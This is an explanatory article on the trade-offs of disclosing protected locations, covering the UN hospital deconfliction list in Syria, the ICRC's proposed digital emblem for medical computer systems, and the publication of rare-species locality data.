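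Individual cases are weak evidence of whether sharing coordinates protected hospitals or endangered them. Al-Khatib's hospital in Aleppo withheld its location and survived. In February 2020, Russian jets bombed al-Fardous and al-Kinanah, two hospitals about 50 metres apart. According to Abyad's source, they had also refused to share their locations. Less than three weeks earlier, a bombardment had killed 12 people at al-Shami hospital in Ariha, which had shared its coordinates.

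There is also no good evidence that displaying a medical emblem protected hospitals. Haar and colleagues had detailed reports on 90 attacks on facilities, and in 13 of those the facility displayed a red cross, red crescent or other medical emblem. Facilities with an emblem were not attacked again significantly more or less often than those without one. With so few emblems, the study could have detected only a large difference. It also covered only facilities that had already been attacked, so it could not test whether an emblem made a first attack less likely. Proposals to mark protected computer systems digitally raise the same question of whether a marker protects what it identifies.

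### The denials

Syria and Russia denied attacking civilian facilities. Syria mainly argued that the buildings were no longer hospitals. In July 2019 it told the UN that terrorist groups had taken over all health facilities in Idlib and turned them into military posts, arms depots and prisons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reports that Syria called 119 hospitals there legitimate targets. Lowcock replied that one of the few facilities Syria had named was a working hospital supported by the UN.

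The Board received nothing to corroborate Syria's claim about Rakaya, and found that staff there were treating patients at the time of the attack. Records from Al-Salam hospital in Idlib province also suggest that it was treating patients. It gave 7,959 consultations in December 2017, but only 465 in January 2018, after a missile hit it on 3 January. Rebels may still have misused some hospitals, since neither the Board nor SAMS could inspect them all. But Syria and Russia would then have had to give a warning before attacking, and SAMS found no warning before any of the attacks it recorded.

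Russia also disputed the accuracy of the list. Its UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that Russia had received 12 false sets of coordinates in July 2019 alone, that some were up to 10 kilometres off, and that one supposed hospital was a weapons store. The New York Times showed some of his claims to be false, but confirmed that at least three aid groups had submitted wrong locations. One group had made 14 errors. A pharmacist had logged its original positions, and OCHA had held them for eight months without noticing the mistakes.

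The wrong positions could not have stopped a pilot from hitting the real hospital by mistake. They also gave Russia a reason to dismiss the entire list, including the correct entries. Checking the positions against a map would have been cheap, but for years OCHA told aid groups that it could not hire more staff to do it.

### The list as proof of what an attacker knew

By the end of 2019, many aid workers no longer expected the list to protect hospitals and hoped only that it would help in a future trial. Defense One's *Why Is Russia Undermining International Efforts in Syria?* (2020) also describes the system as mainly a tool for accountability, because it could be used to show that Russia knew what the sites were.

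To use the list against a commander, a prosecutor would have to show that the aid group submitted the correct position, that OCHA sent it before the strike, and that it reached whoever chose the target. The prosecutor would also have to show that this person attacked the hospital deliberately or recklessly. OCHA's emails can establish when it sent the coordinates. They are weaker evidence of who read the coordinates because, the Board found, OCHA had not systematically required recipients to acknowledge the information.

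Knowledge of the list is hardest to prove for Syria. The Board thought that Syrian forces had probably carried out the strike on Rakaya, but OCHA had sent the coordinates to Russia. Unless there is a record that Russia passed them on, a Syrian officer can still say that he never saw the list. The Board recommended notifying Syria directly, which would have removed this defense but also given the coordinates to the government that the Board thought was probably doing much of the bombing.

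Other evidence can also show that an attacker knew a building was a hospital. A pilot might bomb a hospital once by accident, but many strikes on a well-known one are hard to believe as accidents. The list therefore added less proof for a large hospital than for a small clinic that nobody outside the village knew. Sharing coordinates was also most dangerous for such clinics.

Proof deters attackers only if someone is likely to use it against them. Jan Egeland, who advised the UN on Syria from 2015 to 2018, thinks deconfliction can work if loud and reliable investigations follow every attack, so that attackers know they will face consequences. By December 2019, Russia had cast 14 Security Council vetoes on Syria, including one that blocked a referral to the International Criminal Court. Assad's government fell in December 2024, so prosecutors may now have a better chance of using the record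 against Syrian officers than they did when the hospitals joined the list.

### Russia's withdrawal and lists in other wars

In June 2020 Russia told the UN that it would no longer take part in the deconfliction system. Its UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that this did not threaten aid workers, and he wanted the UN to give the information to the Syrian authorities (RNZ 2020, carrying a Reuters report). He also said that terrorists had used some of the listed facilities, according to TASS's *Some UN deconfliction system’s facilities in Syria used by terrorists*.

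The withdrawal is a poor test of the list's effect because attacks had already fallen. SAMS counted two to six incidents a month from April to June 2020 and zero to three a month for the rest of the year. The end of the big Idlib offensive in March explains the fall better than anything Russia did with its copy of the list. SHCC's *Epidemic of Violence* (2025), the annual report of a coalition that tracks attacks on health care, shows that such attacks in Syria continued in 2024.

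Officials who run similar systems elsewhere report more success. Lowcock said in 2018 that the much larger list in Yemen had largely succeeded in sparing aid operations from accidental harm, and that the UN could not deliver aid safely without it. The Saudi-led coalition that received the list was still accused of bombing hospitals, though it had more reason than Assad to avoid such accusations because it depended on Western weapons and political support.

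In Gaza, a UN study found that notifying the Israeli military had eventually ended strikes on UN facilities during the 2008–09 war, although reports of attacks on hospitals continued in later conflicts. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, which had coordinated its convoy's movements with the Israeli military. The military's inquiry blamed mistaken identification and breaches of its own rules, and the military dismissed two officers. Sharing a location with headquarters is therefore not enough, even where the army accepts that it should spare the site, because the people choosing the target also have to check the location.

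Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that its response to the Syrian hospital list was not limited to Syria. After a strike on a maternity hospital in Mariupol in March 2022, the Russian embassy in London claimed that Ukrainian forces had been using the building. Syria had made a similar claim about the hospitals in Idlib.

### When does sharing coordinates make sense?

*Humanitarian Notification Systems & Intentional Attacks Against Hospitals*, by the legal scholars Allen Weiner and Bailey Ulbricht in Articles of War, argues that notification systems are only as effective as the warring parties' willingness to obey the law. A list gives hospitals no protection from a party that wants to destroy them, and it may help that party find them. The threat of punishment can deter such a party, but only if it expects someone to carry out the threat.

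Sharing the coordinates of a hidden site requires more confidence that the recipient will spare it than sharing those of a well-known one. In an invented example, sharing a large, well-known hospital's coordinates cuts the yearly chance of a mistaken strike from 4 to 1 per cent if the recipient wants to spare it, but raises the chance of a deliberate strike from 50 to 52 per cent if the recipient wants to destroy it. The increase is small because the location is already known. Sharing therefore lowers the overall risk if the chance that the recipient means well is above 40 per cent, the point at which the 3-point reduction and the 2-point increase balance (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2).

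For a clinic in a cave, sharing its location might raise a hostile recipient's chance of hitting it from 10 to 50 per cent. If a well-meaning recipient would lower the risk by only 3 points, the clinic should be about 93 per cent sure that the recipient means well before sharing (0.93 × 3 ≈ 0.07 × 40). Doctors in Idlib had little reason to be that sure of Russia, or even 40 per cent sure. By 2018, joining for protection made little sense for them, although a large hospital lost little by joining and could gain donor money and a record for the courts.

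A warring party that receives the list can also have a motive to attack hospitals because they are protected. Schwab, Krause and Massoud (2023), in *The bombing of hospitals and local violence dynamics in civil wars*, argue that bombing a hospital shows civilians that nowhere is safe, because everyone knows that hospitals are off limits. Tarnas and colleagues found that the risk of people fleeing an area was more than twice as high in months with four or more attacks on health care there. If an attacker wanted to drive people out, confirmation that a building was a working hospital would have made it a better target.

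The UN could give the list only to parties that have respected it. From September 2019, aid groups could already ask OCHA to notify only the parties they chose. Weiner and Ulbricht also suggest withholding the list from parties that attack hospitals on purpose, or blurring the exact locations. But someone would have to decide which parties count as violators, and that could damage the UN's reputation for neutrality. A party that never received the list could also claim later that it did not know where the hospitals were. Blurring the locations has a similar drawback, since a pilot who knows only that a village has a clinic cannot easily avoid hitting it.

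Hospitals facing a hostile air force got more practical help from warnings and evacuation than from the shared list. The group supporting al-Fardous and al-Kinanah monitored the fighting hour by hour and cut back work when the danger rose. Al-Fardous had reduced its operations the day before the jets came, and the staff at al-Kinanah had time to run to the basement after the first explosion. Both hospitals went out of service, but nobody in them died.

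## A digital emblem for protected computer systems

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to give hospitals and relief organisations a machine-readable version of the red cross. Military hackers could then recognise a marked server as medical or humanitarian and leave it alone. As with the list of Syrian hospitals, the worry is that the sign may also help a hostile army find the hospitals it marks. But there would be no central list this time, because each organisation would display the sign on its own systems to anyone who connects.

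According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), an attack in 2022 hit ICRC servers holding personal data on more than 515,000 people, and an attack on the UN's World Food Programme in May 2026 exposed data on 600,000 households in Gaza.

The project began in 2020. Rodenhäuser, Vignati and colleagues set out the proposal for the ICRC in *Digitalizing the Red Cross, Red Crescent and Red Crystal Emblems* (2022), after consulting 44 experts from 16 countries, including former military hackers, security researchers and hospital computer staff.

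### Who would obey it

Armies must already spare hospitals' computers as well as their buildings. The emblem would mainly help attackers who want to obey that rule avoid mistakes. It would not block attacks or create new rights, as the ICRC has told the UN General Assembly.

Rodenhäuser and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a country writes self-spreading malware to disable its enemy's military supply software, then discovers that a hospital uses the same software. If the hospital's machines carry an emblem, the programmers can make the malware skip them. Two real examples of malware, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread indiscriminately around the world and disrupted medical services in several countries.

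The experts discussed four ways to mark a system.

| Design | How it marks a system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| File | A file in a known place on each machine | Attackers see it only once they are inside the network |
| Domain name | A special ending, such as ".emblem" | A new body must run the ending and approve users |
| Internet address | A reserved range of addresses | A new body must allocate them, and one address can serve protected and unprotected systems |
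| ADEM (Authentic Digital Emblem) | Signed messages that the organisation sends out itself | Organisations must manage cryptographic keys and seek endorsements |

Putting every marked system under one domain ending or in one address range would be close to publishing a list of them. The ICRC chose ADEM after nearly four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, write that no international body should control or authorise each use of the emblem, just as none does for the painted cross. With ADEM, someone could still check addresses one by one and compile a list.

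### How ADEM works

ADEM relies on digital signatures. A signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one, which anyone can use to check that the signer produced a message and that nobody altered it. ADEM's designers, at ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn, explain the steps in an annex to the 2022 report, using the example of an imaginary charity that runs hospitals during a war between Alicetan and Bobania.

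1. The charity publishes its main public keys on its own website, which also explains who it is.
2. It asks both governments to endorse those keys. An endorsement is a signed statement that a key belongs to the charity and that the charity may use the emblem. It can restrict the emblem to certain internet addresses. The charity posts the endorsements beside the keys.
3. The charity uses its main keys to sign further keys for its staff, who use theirs to sign the keys on the hospitals' machines. This creates a chain from each machine back to the website.
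4. Software on each machine sends out a signed emblem together with the endorsements in the chain. A router can do this for a whole network, which helps with medical devices whose software the hospital can't change.
5. A Bobanian military hacker who reaches a machine receives the emblem, follows the chain back to the charity's key and checks whether Bobania endorsed it.

The emblem can travel in three ways. The designers prefer TLS, the protocol that secures most websites, because it assures the recipient that nobody has intercepted the emblem. ICMP, which network devices use for short status messages, works on almost any machine but doesn't guarantee delivery. The domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book, requires no change to the machine but works only for systems with a domain name.

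The second step is politically the hardest. The designers expect each military to trust its own government's endorsement and not the enemy's, so a hospital must apply to the government whose forces might attack it. The application reveals who runs the hospital and, if the endorsement restricts addresses, where its computers are on the internet. Doctors in rebel-held Syria would have had to apply to a government that called their hospitals military posts and could have refused. ADEM lets other bodies that an army trusts endorse a hospital instead. As a stopgap, it also allows emblems with no endorsement, though an army has much less reason to believe them.

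### Checking without being noticed

An army won't look for emblems if doing so warns its targets. If checks were detectable, a military headquarters could put up an emblem and treat any check as a warning of attack. Linker (2026), who leads the design of one such emblem, writes in *The Digital Emblem* that its most important users are therefore, unusually, people who want to attack computer systems.

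*ADEM* (2023) calls its solution "covert inspection": a marked machine sends the emblem to visitors without waiting for a special request, so an attacker who checks for it looks like any other visitor. Covert inspection is harder for malware already running inside a machine, since whoever controls the machine may be able to see which files the malware opens. The 2022 annex described this problem as generally unsolved. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) addresses it with a prototype and security proofs.

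Letting attackers check for an emblem undetected makes it harder to prove later what they knew. Many aid workers in Syria eventually hoped their list would provide that proof. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft of the technical requirements, distinguishes three levels of proof. The lowest shows that an attacker could have obtained a valid emblem at the time of the attack, the next that the attacker did obtain it, and the highest that the attacker also verified it. Giving the hospital the second kind would break the rule that checking must be undetectable, and only the attacker can produce the third. A prosecutor would therefore usually have to argue that a commander should have seen the emblem, without a hospital record showing that he did.

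### Taking the emblem down

Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that an emblem can make a targeted attack more likely. They therefore want each organisation to judge its own risk and be able to remove the emblem so that nobody can later determine whether the system ever carried one. Letting the emblem expire isn't enough, because an expired emblem on a hospital's machine, for example, still identifies it as a hospital's.

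No design is likely to meet the test completely. Someone who scanned the hospital last month may have kept a copy of its emblem, and the signature that made the emblem trustworthy makes the copy convincing too. The draft therefore calls for future standards to specify when it is acceptable for someone to learn of a removed emblem.

Computers between the attacker and the hospital store DNS answers for a set time, so an emblem may remain visible for a while after the hospital deletes it. This also helps attackers check for the emblem unnoticed, since their query may never reach the hospital's own server. A shorter storage time would make a deleted emblem disappear sooner and make checks easier to detect.

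### How false emblems would come to light

An army could put the emblem on a military server to protect it. If it invents its own emblem, the emblem will lack an endorsement that the enemy trusts. If it steals a hospital's key, address restrictions can stop the key from working elsewhere. Hackers could also break into an endorsing authority, as they did with DigiNotar and Comodo, two companies that issued certificates for websites. Rodenhäuser and colleagues therefore want a way to revoke endorsements, and suggest that short-lived certificates could also limit the damage.

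A government might also endorse a sham charity of its own and use it as cover. ADEM's designers are considering public logs of organisations' main keys and endorsements, so that outsiders could spot such a charity. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the ICRC's other technical partner, suggested that organisations could declare their emblems in a public ledger while volunteers scanned the internet for undeclared ones. Either record would help expose fraud, but a ledger of marked systems would also be the central list of targets that ADEM otherwise avoids, and a hospital that took down its emblem would still be listed.

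Cryptography can't reveal that a genuine hospital is also storing military files on its server. Someone has to investigate, and governments have to punish such misuse, as they must with the painted red cross.

### Would it lead attackers to hospitals?

The experts consulted for the 2022 report warned most prominently that criminals or hostile states could use emblems to build lists of "soft targets", or to write malware that attacks every marked system at once. An emblem doesn't list a system's flaws, but it shows what kind of system it is, which suggests what flaws it may have. Stéphane Duguin, who runs the Geneva foundation Protect.ngo, told Swissinfo that humanitarian organisations are "easy targets", partly because unstable funding makes it hard for them to invest in security.

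Supporters of the emblem reply that capable attackers find hospitals anyway. The Johns Hopkins researchers point to a criminal gang that targeted American hospitals using only information that was already available. Rodenhäuser and colleagues accept that emblems might help less skilled attackers who couldn't otherwise identify protected systems.

The reply is convincing for a large hospital whose website carries its name. It is less convincing for a field clinic that rents an anonymous server, as it was for the hidden clinics in Syria. The danger also extends beyond hacking. The report warns that emblems on medical devices or data could help an army that is already bombing hospitals to identify and track medical facilities and staff.

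Most of the experts thought the benefits outweighed the risks, while some thought the reverse. These are informed opinions gathered by the organisation that proposed the emblem, and the report gives no count of votes. The report also notes that in March 2020 the news site BleepingComputer asked ransomware gangs whether they would spare health organisations during the pandemic. Several replied that they had never attacked certain facilities, including hospitals, and wouldn't start. If that was true, an emblem could help such gangs avoid attacking those facilities by mistake, but criminals have an obvious interest in making that claim.

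Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told Swissinfo that when the red cross was adopted in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but that the opposite happened. He gave no figures. The comparison is also limited because an enemy had to be near an ambulance to see its cross, whereas anyone in the world could look for digital emblems and attack many marked systems at once. The small study of emblems on Syrian hospitals doesn't settle the question either.

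Tests so far have checked whether the technology works. ETH Zurich's prototype was part of a military exercise with NATO in 2025, and several national Red Cross societies have tried it. Such exercises can show whether soldiers' tools find and verify an emblem, but not whether criminals would seek out marked hospitals.

A better test would be to mark a randomly chosen half of the servers at volunteer hospitals and compare later attacks on the marked and unmarked servers. Using decoy servers instead would avoid the risk to patients, but an emblem on a decoy would be false, and attackers who learned about the decoys would trust real emblems less. Nobody appears to have published either kind of test.

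### The standard and its supporters in late 2026

The ICRC presented the prototype at the CERN physics laboratory in Geneva on 9 July 2026 and began a second phase of testing and refinement that will take several years. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace*, published for the launch, says tests in real conditions are still needed of how organisations deploy the emblem and how others discover, authenticate and verify it.

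The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, started a working group on digital emblems in July 2025. Its charter requires the group to finish the requirements first, then a general architecture, then a protocol based on DNS. The group had planned a final round of comments on the requirements for November 2025 but was still revising them in July 2026. They were then the only document it had adopted, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. ADEM's own specification, Linker's *ADEM Core Specification* (2026), was still an individual proposal. A first standard limited to DNS would leave out machines without domain names, which ADEM's other two channels could reach. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is working on standards in parallel.

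Diplomatic support is broad but commits governments to little. In October 2024 the states party to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement adopted by consensus a resolution encouraging the ICRC to continue its work on the emblem. UNESCO also expressed support for digital emblems in a 2025 resolution. In the *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*, technology companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry coalition, promised to promote the Red Cross version. The ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, presented the project as one of its outstanding cases.

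The Geneva Conventions still do not include the emblem. States could add it by amending a technical annex to the 1977 protocol, as they last did in 1993, or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. Warring parties could also agree among themselves to use it, but they would have to reach that agreement while fighting.

### Hospitals in shared clouds

Many hospitals and charities keep their data in commercial clouds, where the same equipment may also serve an army. Rodenhäuser and colleagues insist that a whole cloud or server may carry the emblem only if it serves exclusively medical or humanitarian purposes, because an enemy may be entitled to attack military data on it. On shared equipment, the emblem would have to cover only the hospital's data, and they leave open how to do that. Fainchtein and colleagues also limit the emblem to services that "solely serve protected purposes".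 A cloud company could make this easier by giving medical customers separate systems, but that would cost money and gather the targets in one place.

Even with a precise emblem, the hospital's data would depend on the data centre's power supply, and the law does not generally allow electricity systems to carry the red cross.

Fainchtein and colleagues suggest that other emblems could identify civilian infrastructure, such as drinking-water reservoirs or an electrical substation that supplies a hospital and has no military purpose. To extend the idea to civilian cloud services, states would have to decide which services qualify and who may vouch for them. Attackers would also have to believe the endorsement and be willing to respect it, which Iran's Revolutionary Guard seems unlikely to do in the Gulf.

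## Rare species: publishing locations and protected status

Scientists who describe a new species traditionally include locality data, meaning records of exactly where a species, site or facility is. Commercial collectors want this information because some hobbyists will pay more than a thousand dollars for an animal that few other people own. A hospital can take down a digital emblem, but a biologist who has published the location of a rare lizard can't delete every copy of the paper, and the lizards can't relocate.

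Conservation bodies also publish lists of endangered species and species banned from trade. These lists may increase demand for a species by showing buyers that it is rare or will soon be illegal to import, though they contain no coordinates that would make the animals easier to find.

### The case for withholding locations

In *Do not publish*, the Australian ecologists Lindenmayer and Scheele (2017) urged biologists to unlearn parts of a publishing culture more than 400 years old. Location records used to appear in journals that few outsiders read, but now anyone can find them in online wildlife atlases and open-access papers.

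Lindenmayer and Scheele write that poachers have targeted more than 20 newly described reptile species, sometimes within months of the description. People who only want a photograph can also disturb animals and damage their habitat, and landowners may stop trusting scientists. The two ecologists had found the endangered pink-tailed worm-lizard on Australian farms, and their research permits required them to upload the locations to public atlases. Soon afterwards, people looking for the lizard were caught trespassing, which upset the farmers and damaged the rocky outcrops where it lives. The timing and the choice of species are fairly good evidence that the trespassers used the atlases, though the article doesn't say whether they admitted it.

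The ecologists would withhold the location of any species that fetches a high price, but would tell the government and give legitimate researchers a way to get the data. They would publish only a broad area for species at moderate risk, and everything for the rest. They think science would lose little, since much of the work on a rare species can be repeated without its exact location. Archaeologists and palaeontologists have long kept their sites secret for similar reasons.

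### The Chinese cave gecko

Their main example is *Goniurosaurus luii*, a nine-inch gecko with bright orange eyes from southern China. L. Lee Grismer, the biologist who described it in 1999, told Guterman (2006), in *Endangered by Research*, that within months the geckos "hit the pet trade with a bang" at $1,500 apiece. He said other scientists who went to the site had told him they found smashed and overturned rocks and no geckos.

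The sequence is less clear in the original paper, *Two New Continental Species of Goniurosaurus* (Grismer, Boyle and Viets, 1999), which already warned that traders were exporting wild geckos for the pet trade "at an alarming rate". China, Vietnam and the European Union later proposed restricting the trade under CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species. Their proposal, in CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2019), cites the 1999 paper for a dealer who had shipped more than 10,000 geckos of the two new species to the United States. According to one passage in the proposal, collectors wiped out *G. luii* at its original site shortly after the description. According to another, they had overexploited it before the description.

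So at least some collectors found the geckos without the paper, which makes the case weak evidence that the published location led collectors to the site. Publication may still have made matters worse by naming the animal and making it known as new, which could help explain why buyers paid $1,500 for it.

The story has also changed in the retelling. *A decision tree for assessing the risks and benefits of publishing biodiversity data* (Tulloch, Auerbach and colleagues, 2018) says that *G. luii* died out locally in Vietnam, but the stripped site that Grismer described was in China. According to the CITES proposal, researchers studied a living population in northern Vietnam in 2014, and dealers were still paying villagers there to catch the geckos in 2018. The species that surveyors could no longer find in Vietnam was its relative *G. araneus*.

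### Did collectors need the papers?

Other cases link collectors to scientific papers more or less directly.

| Species | What scientists published | What happened | Link between the paper and the collectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese cave geckos, *G. yingdeensis* and *G. liboensis* | Exact locations, 2010 and 2013 | Wild-caught animals went on sale soon afterwards | The scientist who published them says collectors used his papers |
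| Lao newt | Location, 2002 | Dealers sold it online by 2006 | Nobody else had published anything on the species |
| Brazilian tarantulas | Several papers by one expert | Officials caught smugglers | The smugglers were carrying copies |
| "Living rock" cactus, Mexico | A vague location in 1992, and none for two sites found later | Poachers had taken nearly every plant by 2002 | None, since poachers found the plants without an exact location |
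| Slipper orchid, Peru | Description, 2002 | Collectors stripped four sites within about a year | Doubtful, since a dealer had the plant before scientists did |

The smugglers' copies are the only physical evidence here that anyone consulted the science, and they don't show that the smugglers needed it to find the spiders. The gecko claim comes from the biologist Yang Jianhuan, who made it in an email to Live Science for *For Rare-Species Poachers, Scientific Journals Are Treasure Maps*. He may have inferred it from the timing. Toropov (2021) also reports that *G. liboensis* appeared for sale online soon after it was described.

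The newt is the best evidence that published locations guide collectors. It was known from only two streams, and its discoverer, Bryan Stuart, told Mongabay for *The dark side of new species discovery* that dealers had used his paper as a "roadmap". However, Stuart learned that the German and Japanese collectors had hired local people to catch the newts, so his paper may mainly have told foreigners that the animal existed and which part of Laos to ask in.

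The gecko trade in Vietnam seems to work in a similar way. For *A case study on trade in threatened Tiger Geckos (Goniurosaurus) in Vietnam*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) questioned five dealers in 2018 and found that villagers living near the geckos usually caught them. Villagers don't need a scientific paper to find local animals. The geckos sold for $7 to $25 in Vietnamese pet shops and $100 to $150 when exported to Thailand or Indonesia, and most of those exported reportedly went on to Europe and the United States. In *Endemic Creature Under the Risk of Extinction*, a study of another Vietnamese gecko, hunters said that one person could catch about 1,500 to 3,000 a month.

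A foreign dealer who can hire villagers therefore needs to know only what to ask for and roughly where. RAND similarly concluded that maps of American infrastructure help attackers more in choosing a target than in planning an attack. If collectors use papers the same way, hiding exact coordinates does little good when the paper still names the mountain. Yang and a colleague kept the collecting sites confidential when they described two more geckos in 2015. But local people already caught both species occasionally for traditional medicine, and by 2018 at least one dealer seemed to be confusing one of them with *G. luii* in Facebook advertisements.

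Tulloch and colleagues searched the scientific literature in August 2017 and found mostly anecdotes, with few cases that directly linked a population's decline to publication of its location. They found no published cases for animals that people hunt for food or traditional medicine. A better test would match species described with exact locations to similar species described without them, then compare how soon wild-caught animals came up for sale. Price and ease of access would have to be similar in both groups, because biologists are most likely to withhold the locations of species that collectors want. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

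### What secrecy costs

Despite the newt's fate, Stuart told Guterman that the conservation benefits of publishing locations far outweigh the harm. In most countries the law can protect a rare species only if it has a scientific name and the government knows where it lives. He recommended that biologists work with the government on protection before they publish. Eleven years later, in Serpent Research's *Call to keep secrets on rare species draws reluctant support* (2017), he still thought that locations were crucial to conservation and called withholding them "only a temporary measure".

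Keeping locations secret can also leave species exposed to development. Forestry and farming threaten more land species than collectors do. A developer who doesn't know about a colony may destroy it by accident, and campaigners need records to challenge a development. W. John Kress, a botanist at the Smithsonian Institution, told Guterman that habitat loss threatens far more plants than poaching does, and that scientists will need to know where the plants once grew.

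Missing records also make it hard to tell which species are threatened. Tulloch and colleagues report that shared records were critical to recent reassessments of birds found only in Bolivia or Australia. Without those records, the extinction risk of up to two-thirds of the species examined would have remained uncertain.

In *Publish openly but responsibly*, which appeared in *Science* seven weeks after Lindenmayer and Scheele's article, Lowe and colleagues (2017) argued for openness with safeguards. One such safeguard comes from TERN, an Australian network that stores ecological data. Its licensing policy lets authors work with the repository's managers to identify sensitive records and decide how to handle them before publication. This depends on the repository keeping the data secure, and on researchers elsewhere having something similar. Scheele and Lindenmayer (2017) say nobody has yet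 worked out how to organise secure databases for the whole world.

Lindenmayer and Scheele would publish most records, and their critics would hide some, so the two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on what to do when nobody yet knows whether collectors will want a species.

### A decision tree for releasing records

Tulloch and colleagues turned the trade-off into a decision tree. The first question is whether people would take the species for its monetary value as a pet, medicine or food, or visit its habitat to see it. The next questions are whether people can reach the site, whether measures such as fences or access bans already limit the harm, and whether the data would help protect the species from its other threats.

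Different answers in the decision tree lead to different recommendations about what to publish. The location of the Vangunu giant rat in the Solomon Islands can be public, because the rat has no market value, its forest is remote, and the main danger is logging. For *Rafflesia*, the giant parasitic flower that tourists visit in Malaysia, the recommendation is to publish the places but not which species grows there. Planners then know that a site matters, while tourists have less information about what they could see there. For the spawning grounds of valuable reef fish, the decision tree recommends hiding both the species and the place.

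The coelacanth is the most striking example in favour of openness. Divers found the fish off South Africa in 2000, and its location became public. Tulloch and colleagues say the publicity helped to create marine protected areas and a research programme that has brought in more than $6 million of government money. The funding figure comes from a South African research institute, and nobody can say how much would have come without publication. Publishing a location is also much safer when collectors can hardly reach the species, and the coelacanth lives in deep caves.

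The decision tree is weakest for newly discovered species, whose market value may be unknown. Tulloch and colleagues recommend restricting the data until more is known, which seems right because publishing a location can't be undone. A record that was harmless when published may also become sensitive later. Several once-common American ash species became critically endangered in 2017 because of an invasive insect.

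### Rounding coordinates

Many databases publish approximate locations for sensitive species rather than withholding them. The guide of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international body that puts species records online, recommends rounding coordinates more coarsely for more sensitive species. According to Tulloch and colleagues, the steps are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 degrees, and the guide advises withholding the location entirely for species of high biological significance that face a high threat.

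Suppose a colony lies at 30.2764° north and 12.8391° east (an invented location). Rounded to the nearest 0.1 degree, the record reads 30.3° north, 12.8° east. A reader can infer that the colony is between 30.25° and 30.35° north and between 12.75° and 12.85° east. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, and a degree of longitude shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so the search area for a rounding step of *s* degrees is:

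area ≈ (111 × *s*) × (111 × *s* × cos latitude) square kilometres

For a step of 0.1 degrees, this gives 11.1 × 9.6 km, or about 106 square kilometres. A step of 0.01 degrees leaves about 1.06 square kilometres. A step of 0.001 degrees leaves roughly one hectare, which a collector could search in an hour or so, so it gives almost no protection against somebody willing to go there.

Even the coarsest rounding protects a species less than the area suggests if the paper also describes its habitat. A collector who can search one hectare an hour would need up to 10,600 hours to cover 106 square kilometres, or more than three and a half years of eight-hour days. If the paper says that the species lives only on limestone cliffs, and cliffs cover 2 per cent of that area, the search would take at most about 27 days, or under three days for a team of ten. This is why Lindenmayer and Scheele want biologists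 to be careful with habitat descriptions as well as coordinates.

Rounding has one advantage over moving each record by a random distance. Someone with many randomly shifted records of the same colony can average them and get close to its true position, but records rounded the same way mostly fall on the same point, so they reveal no more than one record would.

Conservation planners need exact locations to map suitable habitat, and Tulloch and colleagues say that rounded ones make the maps useless. They suggest giving the precise data to the mapmakers and publishing the finished map. A map with squares ten metres wide can still lead a collector to good places to search, but it doesn't show which of them the species lives in.

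### Delay and licences

Australia's night parrot shows how delaying publication can help. Nobody knew of a living population until 2013, when one turned up in Queensland. Only a few conservation professionals, officials and researchers learned the exact location, and they kept the bird's call secret because birdwatchers could have used a recording to find it. In 2016 the state government closed the site to visitors and made unlawful entry punishable by imprisonment. Researchers then released the call and information on the parrot's habitat, and people using the recording have since found at least three more populations.

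This is encouraging evidence for keeping a location secret at first and publishing it later, although it doesn't prove that an early release would have harmed the parrot. The delay was useful because the government used it to protect the site. The "living rock" cactus also survived for about a decade after scientists gave only a vague location, but it apparently received no comparable protection in that time, and poachers eventually found it.

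Licensed access is a more permanent arrangement. The conservation group Science and Conservation of Fish Aggregations shares the locations of reef-fish spawning sites with researchers who sign confidentiality agreements. The researchers can use the data to plan protected areas but may not publish maps that identify the sites. A licence deters scientists, who could harm their careers by breaking it, more than dealers who obtain a copy of the data.

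Rules also differ between databases. In 2006 the Australian consultant Arthur Chapman surveyed 102 people who worked with plant and animal collections. Most said they restricted sensitive records in some way, but their methods varied. If one database rounds a location to 0.1 degrees and another publishes it exactly, the rounding does not hide it. Tulloch and colleagues therefore want every database to follow the same rule for a given species or population.

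### How a hidden location gets out

Museum records are the most obvious source of leaked locations, because biologists normally deposit at least one specimen of a new species in a collection, labeled with the place they found it. Guterman pointed out in 2006 that poachers had to hunt for articles in obscure journals, but anyone could check many institutions' records online. A journal that removes the location from an article therefore protects the species only if the museum withholds it too.

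Removing the location from one record may not be enough. Collectors often catch several species on the same trip, so a published record with the same collector and date may reveal the withheld location. Photographs can also reveal a site. A phone may store coordinates in the image file, and a recognisable ridge in the background can identify the site even after the coordinates are removed. The field lacks good figures on how often poachers reconstruct locations in these ways.

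Social media makes locations even harder to control, because visitors can post ones that scientists have agreed to hide, and journal policies can't prevent this. Tulloch and colleagues mention a pair of painted snipe that abandoned their nest after birdwatchers shared its location.

### Can protected status raise demand?

Conservation lists can also affect how much people want an animal. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006), in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction*, argue that people value rarity so highly that their search for rare species can drive those species to extinction. Standard economics predicts otherwise, because the last few animals cost more to find than they are worth.

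An invented example shows how the two predictions differ. Suppose catching a lizard costs $20 when 1,000 are left, and the cost doubles each time the number left halves. With 100 left, it costs $200. If the price stays at $50, collectors stop well before then and the species may recover. If rarity pushes the price to $500, they continue, and every lizard they take makes the rest more desirable. Collecting then stops only if the cost overtakes the price, and by that time there may be too few lizards left to breed.

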